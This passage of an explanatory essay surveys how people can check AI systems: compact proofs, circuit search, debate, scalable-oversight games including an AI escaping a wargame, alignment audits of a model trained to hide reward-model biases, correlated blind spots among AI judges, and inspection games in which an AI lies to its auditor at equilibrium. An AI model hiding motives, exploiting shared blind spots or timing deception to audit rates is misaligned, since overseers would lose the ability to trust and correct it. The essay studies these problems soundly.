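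When the researchers simplified several parts of the network at once, each simplification introduced a small error. Their proof had to allow for all these errors combining in the worst way, which made the bound useless, although the real combined error was orders of magnitude smaller. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. This could be a serious obstacle to using such proofs on large language models, which have dozens of layers.

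Later work has not applied compact proofs to anything close to a modern language model. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied them to networks with one hidden layer that had learned a problem from group theory. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

Researchers who want guarantees about larger models have mostly sought weaker ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that an attention mechanism persists for inputs close to a given one. The closest earlier attempt it cites is a proof about a small network that finds the largest number. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study readable replacement networks like the one Lindsey's team used for Haiku's sum. In one of their examples, replacing a word with a synonym changes the main features from the "pathogen"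 sense of "culture" to the "workplace" sense. A safety monitor that relied on those features would then let a dangerous request through.

Ladner and Althoff calculate an upper limit on how far a replacement network can depart from the original across all such rewordings. Special training lowered that limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive every rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings. The method works on only one layer at a time because current verifiers can't handle a whole model.

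### Finding a circuit and checking it

Researchers often explain a behaviour by naming a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to produce it. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable. Even finding the smallest circuit that gives the network's answer on a single input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest doesn't generally make the search easy.

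The difficulty of finding a circuit would not matter much if checking it were easy, since a more capable system could do the search. A checker can easily test one input by running both the circuit and the full network and comparing their answers. A claim that they agree on every input is much harder to check. A single disagreement would refute it, but confirming it requires ruling out every possible disagreement, and no known method does that quickly for every network. A claim that no smaller circuit would work has the same problem.

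*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a circuit that looks minimal but isn't. One component computes the answer, and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of those two alone breaks the circuit, so each looks essential, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified a weaker kind of circuit that takes less computation to find. It must work and contain at least one component whose removal would break it. If components are removed in a fixed order, removing one more must at some point cause a failure, because the full network works and an empty one doesn't. A binary search, which halves the range each time, finds such a point in about 20 checks for a network with a million components. Removing the components one by one would take up to a million checks, and repeating the process until every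 remaining component is essential could take around a trillion.

Each check may take a lot of computation if it has to cover a range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used such checks to find circuits in image-recognition networks that provably match the full network throughout a region around chosen images. Circuits found by ordinary methods could fail after tiny changes to the image.

### Letting two AI systems argue

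Most questions people ask an AI have no formal statement to check. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a substitute for formal checking, with two AI systems arguing for opposite answers and a weaker judge picking the winner. Suppose the question is whether a 10,000-line program ever sends customer data to an outside server. One system answers no. The other answers yes and points to line 4,112, so the judge has to read only that line and whatever the two sides dispute about it. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover.

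The proposal relies on the honest debater being able to point to the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how this can fail when a dishonest debater uses what they called an obfuscated argument. Such an argument might have 1,000 steps, one of which is false, without anyone knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true claims need one.

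In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version, called prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two sides repeat the process on that smaller claim until the judge can settle what is left.

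Suppose the estimator gives each step of the 1,000-step argument a 99.9% probability. If the errors are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To do better, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, and it can't do that reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The guarantee for honest provers applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in these probabilities. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps isn't stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises that of the conclusion from about 37% to about 90%. The judge may have no way to tell which figure is right. An honest prover would need a stable argument instead, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may not have one.

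### Oversight across a gap in ability

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that appeared there. This gave the judges evidence they could rely on without trusting either side, which may be part of why debate helped so much.

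Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated each model separately in the two roles. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Elo scores from a public chatbot ranking. For an opponent 400 points above the overseer, they estimated these chances of success:

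| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, while an overseer playing at random would almost never win the other games. Engels and colleagues are more encouraged by the trend in debate, where more capable models made better judges but not more successful debaters. That trend is promising if judges keep improving, but it doesn't help a judge who is already 400 points behind.

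In the backdoor game, general ability helped the opponents more than it helped the overseers. This was because more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they got better at hiding working ones.

The estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. When opponents have the advantage over equally capable overseers, adding steps can lower the overall chance of success, and a single check is best.

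These figures come from lines fitted to the results of simple games, so they are rough guides to real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons for deceiving might behave differently. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and today's models far outperform them.

### What makes a claim cheap to check

Several properties recur in the cases where a weaker party can check a stronger one. Typical self-explanations lack most of them:

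| Property | A claim that has it | Typical self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An exact meaning | A theorem stated in Lean | Usually lacks it. "Age was an important factor" doesn't say how important. |
| Separate steps that a reader can check one by one | A Lean proof | Usually lacks it. Prose rarely shows which claim depends on which. |
| Errors that lead to a visible failure | A false total | Often lacks it. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 predicts the right sums. |
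| A valid result even if the explanation is wrong | A compact proof | Lacks it. The reader has only the model's word. |
| A test whose answer the prover can't know in advance | The secret coin toss | Can have it, if the auditor uses prompts the model hasn't seen. |
| One case is enough to settle it | A finished Sudoku | Sometimes has it. Claims with "always", "never" or "smallest" don't. |

A different format could make a model's explanation easier to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that checking a scientific paper takes a lot of work because each reader has to reconstruct the argument from the prose. Ma suggests that authors also publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions, with the links between them, so that readers can check one piece at a time. A model could set out its explanation in the same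 way. This would make a false claim easier to isolate, but the reader would still need evidence from outside the explanation to show that it was false.

How much checking is needed also depends on the question. A doctor can use one new prompt to check whether a blood pressure of 110 would have changed a model's assessment, but would have to try every smaller change to check that none of them would have changed it. Neither test would show how the model reached its assessment. Checking a claim about mechanism, such as Haiku's account of carrying the 1, requires examining the network itself.

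## Can a second AI do the checking?

Examining a network takes hours of skilled work, and AI developers have more and more to examine. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People can't check all this work by hand, so the usual answer is to have another model check it. Even the 26% estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

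### Agents as auditors

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has harmful goals or habits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) argues that using AI agents for audits saves researchers' time and makes auditing methods easier to test. Researchers can have an agent audit the same model repeatedly with different tools, starting each time without knowledge of what earlier audits found, which a person would remember.

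One such test is a game in which the auditor wins by finding the single motive behind all of a model's odd behaviour. The model is the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained to please automated graders. They first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

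In 2025, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same game in 2026 to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Their agent had a different design, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They gave it various combinations of four tools: conversation with the model, an autoencoder's descriptions, a sparse autoencoder's list of active features, and a search of the training data. What the autoencoder added depended on which data the agent could search:

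- **No training data.** Agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.
- **All the training data.** The autoencoder also raised the win rate here. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition.
- **Only the text from the first stage of training.** Search alone worked well, because a query such as "reward model" led almost straight to the Oxford documents. The autoencoder added nothing.

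Agents that could search only the first-stage text did better than agents that could search all the data. Those with all the data tended to assume the misbehaviour came from later training, and mostly searched there.

When the agent succeeded without training data, it typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of the model's activations, and found one that mentioned "known reward model biases". The autoencoder helped the agent connect a habit to its motive, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

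The improvement is real, but most audits still failed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an agent finds such motives 15% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the agent finds nothing, the developer's estimate should fall only to about 46%. At the pooled detection rate of 42%, it would fall to about 37%.

The game may also be easier than a real audit. The model had learned from documents that named its motive, so the autoencoder had an existing phrase to produce. A motive that arose by accident might have no name. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

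Audits do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent together examined two benign models and three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model.

### Claude at every step

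In the 2026 game, a Claude model filled every role. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the explainer was a retrained copy of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor, and Claude Opus 4.6 read the auditor's reports and decided which won.

To check the last step, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with them. They then used the final instructions for every run. Because they had tuned the grader on those 22 reports, its agreement with their grades is weak evidence of how well it would grade others. They also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, since an earlier version of the grader had undervalued it. The rule seems reasonable, but it could favor autoencoders, which supply this kind of evidence.

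This chain matters less in the game than it would in a real audit. The researchers had planted the motive, so the grader only had to compare each report with a known answer. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, and a blind spot shared by Claude models could affect the explainer, the auditor and the grader.

*Pramana* (2026) describes the resulting regress. To measure an AI judge's accuracy, you need the right answers. If you don't have them, you can ask a stronger judge, but then you have to measure that judge's accuracy too. Planted problems partly solve this, but only if the auditor does about as well on problems nobody planted.

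### Two checkers and one mistake

A second checker is useful to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they will miss 1% of errors (10% × 10%). If they miss exactly the same errors, together they will still miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

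joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With 10% for both checkers, this comes to 1% + ρ × 9%. The two middle rows below use average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of models:

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Errors both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
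| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 33 |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 42 |
| Identical blind spots | 1 | 100 |

Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The questions may explain some of this. One wrong option may seem especially plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong.

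A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a weaker model to check a stronger one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the researchers measured similarity as

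κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes become more alike. They had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a bigger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and the small Qwen 41%.

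Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that they haven't shown similarity causes the higher marks. But if the trend continues, AI checkers will share more blind spots as people come to depend on them more.

Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

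n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would almost never be. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

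The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people often disagree about these sentences too. But by the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

Weighting the votes might recover some of the loss. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) studied 18 models and found that judges more dependent on the models they judged approved too much. Giving dependent judges less weight worked better than a simple majority vote. But Kohli found that standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

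Many developers would instead choose a checker from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They read each model's judgement from its activations using two kinds of linear probe. With one probe, pairs of models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the other, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of family seems rather unimportant.

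The formula shows why accuracy usually matters more. In the table, changing to a different family reduces the errors that both checkers miss from 42 to 33. Keeping the same family but halving each checker's miss rate to 5% reduces them to 20. Reading activations instead of text also helped by improving accuracy. It cut the rate at which both models accepted a false claim from 13.3% to 9.1%, even though the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors made from text.

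Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false, and this test alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The test can't detect when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

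These studies use questions with known answers. Two models judging an account of a network's internals might share more mistakes than they do on such questions, or fewer, and it would be harder to tell which. Models might also deliberately cover for one another, which would make their errors correlated.

### A reviewer that believes the draft is good

A checker can also fail because it doesn't look. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs written by AI. Each brief contained nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for each of three companies. The figures came from company filings made after the models' training data ended, so the reviewer couldn't have memorised them. Some briefs had one figure deliberately changed to be wrong.

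The reviewer could look up any line of a company's accounts, and nine lookups covered everything. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. With those values, a full check is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts were faulty, a rate of 30%. Lijo told the reviewer either the true rate or a rate ten times too low:

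| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs that reached the client with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate, 30% | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat the figure as unverified | 26 of 40 | 17.5% |

A reviewer told the 3% figure made, on average, 7.2 fewer lookups out of nine, and it let through 9 of the 12 faulty drafts. The warning hardly helped. In 26 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

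The failure was due entirely to the false error rate given to the reviewer. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Its decision to skip the check was also correct given that rate, since 3% is below 4.5%.

This makes a chain of AI checkers more fragile than the formula for joint misses suggests. The formula assumes that both checkers look. If the first model wrongly reports that a system is reliable, and the second uses that report to decide how hard to look, the second may not check at all. Withholding the first model's verdict may be safer than showing it with a warning. Lijo cites work on code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading notes restored a model's ability to find flaws.

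The experiment was small and used one reviewer model, with planted errors and explicit prices. A model without a price list might behave differently. AI review can also be wasteful. In a separate comparison, the same reviewer checked every line of 20 ordinary drafts by Claude Haiku 5.5 and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long.

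### Should AI study AI at all?

Some people object to delegating interpretability even if the checker is accurate. A forum post from 2023, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, makes the argument about AGI, meaning AI that is better than people in most domains:

1. An AI that is good enough at interpretability could work out the algorithms that its own network uses to think.
2. It could then rewrite some or all of itself as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about than billions of weights.
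3. It could improve that code directly, without expensive training, and each improvement would make the next one easier.
4. Its abilities would soon outgrow the safety training it had received, which was designed for a less capable system.
5. Developers should therefore not let an advanced AI study its own weights, or automate interpretability with intelligent machines.

The post makes an exception for narrow tools. It also calls automating interpretability good at the time of writing, so its objection is to continuing the practice once the systems become much more capable.

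The second step looks weakest. The post itself says that its shakiest assumption may be that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware. A network may also not be reducible to a program much simpler than its weights. And a ban on self-study would not stop models from speeding up the development of their successors through ordinary research and programming, which they can already do.

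One reader of the post objected that interpretability might also expose bad goals before they did harm. The reply was that a network probably doesn't contain an explicit statement of its goals. Another reader pointed out that researchers usually mean interpretability done with outside tools, not by an AI examining itself, but added that an advanced AI would probably get access to those tools too.

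A slower version of the worry seems harder to dismiss. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's concern that if AI systems build their successors, occasional faults in their goals could accumulate, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control. This could happen without any system rewriting itself as code, as long as the models checking each generation overlook the same faults as the models that built it, and the evidence on shared errors makes that plausible.

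The argument for delegating checks to a second AI is that very little checking may happen otherwise. People can also delegate the search for a problem and still verify what the AI finds. In one of Anthropic's 2025 audits, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the guess and confirmed it. Anyone can repeat that test by asking the model a few questions. A report that a model has no hidden motive can't be checked this way, so its value depends on how skilled and thorough the auditor was.

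## When is it rational to stop checking?

An auditor who has found nothing wrong with a model's explanation can always look for another hour, but that hour has a cost and may be unlikely to reveal a problem. Lijo gave an AI reviewer this choice in an experiment, and also worked out mathematically when a checker should stop.

### The break-even error rate

Lijo's model concerns someone who receives a piece of work from an AI, such as a brief or an explanation. It uses four quantities:

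- *q* is the probability that the work contains an error that matters.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once someone has found it.
- *c* is the number of minutes an error costs later if it slips through.

The model treats checking as a search for a lost object. As long as an error is there and nobody has found it, every minute of looking has the same chance of success. After *V* minutes, the probability of still having missed it is e^(−*V*/κ). Bernard Koopman used this rule in a 1946 report for the US Navy, and Koopman (1957) returned to the question of how best to distribute search effort. Lijo's formula is the simplest case, with only one place to search. The derivation is short:

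1. The expected cost in minutes is the checking time, plus repairs to errors the checker finds, plus damage from errors the checker misses: *V* + *q*(1 − e^(−*V*/κ))*R* + *q*e^(−*V*/κ)*c*.
2. After *V* minutes, another minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about (*q*/κ)e^(−*V*/κ). Finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes.
3. Checking should continue until the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute.
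4. This happens at *V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).
5. If *q* is below *q*†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, so the best checking time is zero.

The quantity *q*† is the break-even error rate. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to undo if it slips through. The break-even rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of outputs with an error after checking |
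|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

An AI that makes a tenth as many errors saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but just as many errors slip through, because a careful person stops checking once the remaining risk falls to the break-even rate, whatever the initial risk was. Better AI therefore shortens the work without reducing the errors that remain, until it is good enough that nobody should check it at all.

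Making errors easier to find leaves fewer of them in the finished work. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2 and the AI's error rate is 10%, the best checking time falls to 6.8 minutes and only 0.34% of outputs still contain an error. As Ma points out, every reader of a scientific paper has to spend time checking it again. With these numbers, a clearer layout saves each reader about 8.6 minutes in total, so for 100 readers it would be worth up to 14 hours of the author's time.

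The exact figures depend on the search rule. De Guenin (1961) considered this rule fairly realistic for many military searches but saw drawbacks elsewhere, and he solved the problem for detection rules of any shape in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*. When Lijo tried other shapes, the share of errors let through was no longer constant. But Lijo proves that under any such rule, someone who overrates the AI will check no longer than a well-informed person and let through at least as many errors.

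### Stopping because checking is hard

Errors are harder to find when an explanation concerns a system that the checker doesn't understand. With the AI's error rate fixed at 10% and the same stakes, the formula gives:

| Average time to find an error (κ) | Best checking time | Share of outputs with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 3.4% |
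| 40 minutes | 16 minutes | 6.8% |
| 59 minutes or more | none | 10% |

As the search gets harder, checking time rises at first, because a harder search warrants more time, and then falls as the search becomes less worthwhile. At 59 minutes, a careful person stops checking and accepts a one in ten chance of losing ten hours.

People can therefore rationally stop checking either because the AI is good or because checking is hard, and an observer may not be able to tell which from the time spent. Someone checking outputs with a 1% error rate and κ at 5 minutes should spend just under a minute, and so should someone checking outputs with a 10% error rate and κ at 58 minutes. Afterwards, 0.85% of the first person's outputs still contain an error, compared with 9.8% of the second person's.

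Explanations of a model's internals are probably well into the hard range. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the traced circuits for one short prompt. If finding an error took three hours on average, the break-even rate would be about 31%. A rational user facing a ten-hour loss would then check none of the explanations, even if three in ten were wrong.

That user might do better to ignore the explanations. Lijo's formula leaves this option out, but *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do the task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small difference in skill can abruptly change which choice is best. Using the explanation with a 10% error rate unchecked loses the user 60 minutes on average, so anyone who would lose less time by going without it should do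 so. Doing the work by hand may be impossible, though, if the task is to explain a system that nobody else understands.

### An error rate that nobody knows

The formula assumes that the checker knows *q*. To establish it, someone has to audit a random sample of outputs thoroughly enough to find every error. If the true error rate were 0.85%, a sample of 352 outputs would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Lijo therefore needs 352 error-free audits to be 95% confident that the rate is below break-even. A single error would raise the number to about 560.

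This kind of audit needs ground truth, which self-explanations usually lack. Lindsey's team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they traced. At that rate, and at three hours per trace, 352 usable traces would take over 4,200 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Even then, the result would apply only to one model and one kind of question, and the prompts that researchers can trace may be the ones that models explain best.

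In practice people have to guess, and some wrong guesses cost more than others. Take someone who believes that the AI is wrong 1% of the time when the true rate is 10%. This person checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, so the work looks faster, but 8.5% of outputs still contain an error afterwards. After subtracting the time saved, the mistake costs 33.5 minutes per output. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, and treats a 1% error rate as 10%, loses only 7 minutes. In general, if the true rate is *m* times what the checker believes, the loss is

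κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*),

provided that both the true and the believed rates are above break-even. Without good evidence, it is therefore safer to trust too little than too much.

People who supervise a machine may never learn from experience whether it is better than they are, according to an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan cited in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026). One reason is verification bias, which arises because people learn the truth only about the cases they verify. Someone who has stopped checking also can't notice if the AI gets worse, so there is reason to keep checking a few outputs at random even when each check takes more effort than it saves.

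In Qi and Wang's model, people divide limited effort among many projects and put less into each one as the AI becomes more capable. If they overrate the AI, they can cut their effort so fast that, over some range, a larger AI model lowers their total output. If they underrate it, a larger AI model still raises output, but more slowly.

### Errors that checking misses

A given checking method can't find some errors, however long the checker searches. Testing Haiku on more sums would never expose its false account of carrying the 1, as long as it kept adding correctly. Suppose 10% of a set of explanations are wrong and the method can't detect half of those errors. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 8.9 because there is less to find, and 5.8% of the explanations are still wrong after checking.

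Errors may also get harder to find as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets, and argues that checking very accurate output can therefore take more work. If an AI's error rate fell from 10% to 2% but the average time to find an error doubled to 10 minutes, a careful person would check for under two minutes. After checking, about 1.7% of outputs would still contain an error, twice as many as with the less accurate AI. A higher volume of work can also outweigh an improvement in accuracy. In an example from the same paper, a review agency receives three times as many applications because of AI. Better screening halves the chance that each decision is wrong, but the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications.

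The model also assumes that errors are accidental. A system that wanted to mislead its checker would choose the errors that take longest to find, and would adjust to how often people checked. Economists study this problem with inspection games. Suppose an audit takes 30 minutes and always exposes a deliberate falsehood, which would otherwise waste 600 minutes. If the system lied more than 5% of the time, the auditor would check everything and the system would not benefit from lying. If it never lied, the auditor would stop checking and the system would benefit from lying again. As *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains, the only equilibrium in such a game has both violations and inspections happening some of the time. In this example, the system lies 5% of the time at equilibrium.

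Heavier penalties don't change that 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the game to an AI system and its auditor, and notes that a larger penalty for the system only lets the auditor check less often. How often the system misbehaves depends on what the auditor gains and loses by checking. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which offenders responded to penalties more than this theory predicts, so the result may be too pessimistic. The result holds only if the system gains from lying and knows roughly how often people check.

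### What a missed error costs, and who pays

A single value for *c* works well if missed errors each lose roughly the same amount of time. But if one in a thousand loses 10 million minutes, or about 80 years of one person's work, the average loss rises from 600 minutes to about 10,600. The break-even error rate then drops to 0.047%, and certifying it takes more than 6,300 clean audits. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time only about doubles, to 27 minutes, because it grows with the logarithm of *c*. An average is also a poor guide to an irrecoverable loss, since time saved on other outputs can't make up for it.

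The person who checks often loses only part of the time that a missed error wastes. If a missed error takes 60 minutes from the checker and 540 from other people, the checker breaks even at an error rate of 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the checker would rationally stop at once, although 12 minutes of checking would be better for everyone taken together.

Huang and colleagues show that better AI can make this conflict worse. In their standard example, where nobody is biased or misinformed, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average by using the AI's answer. Doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, so it is better to do the work. If the AI improves to 70%, the average loss falls to 0.7 units, and a worker who is bad at checking will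 hand over the task unchecked. The AI's improvement therefore lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%. The worker gains, but the employer, for whom a success is worth 26 units more than a failure, loses.

An employer could pay people to check, but this becomes expensive as AI improves. Suppose that checking an item thoroughly takes $5 worth of effort and catches every error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 10 percentage points, so a bonus for correct results has to be at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile. At a 1% error rate, the bonus has to be at least $500, and the employer pays it on nearly every item. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends a result by Bastani and Cachon to prove that under every payment scheme based only on accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches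 zero.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer puts a known error in 5% of the items and pays $100 for each one the worker corrects, checking earns $5 per item on average, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or workers will learn to spot them. Someone also has to know the right answers, which is again difficult with self-explanations. Planted habits would provide known answers, but they may be unusually easy to find.

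Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which they write as

cost to verify = wage × time until the truth comes out / experience.

Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more to verify than anyone will pay fall into the "runaway risk zone". Companies still have a reason to use AI for them, because they keep the gains while much of the harm falls on others. Self-explanations are an extreme case, since people may never find out how a model actually reached an answer. Hiring better experts may not help either, because an expert who checks twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour makes each check more expensive.

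Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify to widen. In their model, computing power keeps growing, while people learn to check through practice, including the junior work that AI takes over. This forecast depends heavily on those assumptions, and better tools for checking could change it. Their argument that companies will check too little is more convincing, because it requires only that companies bear less than the full harm of their errors. Companies would be willing to spend more on checking if they were liable for more of that harm.

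But more checking isn't always better for society. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to tasks that only look like success, such as passing a test without solving the problem. This diversion raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone. When all companies pay for more verification, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for labour and therefore wages. Higher wages make further useful work less profitable, so the agents, which partly pursue profit, have more reason to divert computing power. Spending more on verification alone may therefore not leave people better off, but Pinter finds that they can gain if companies together shift a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification.

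## When do people in fact stop checking?

Lijo's formula for when to stop checking needs numbers that most people can only guess. Psychologists were studying such guesses in pilots and industrial plant operators long before chatbots existed.

### A good record

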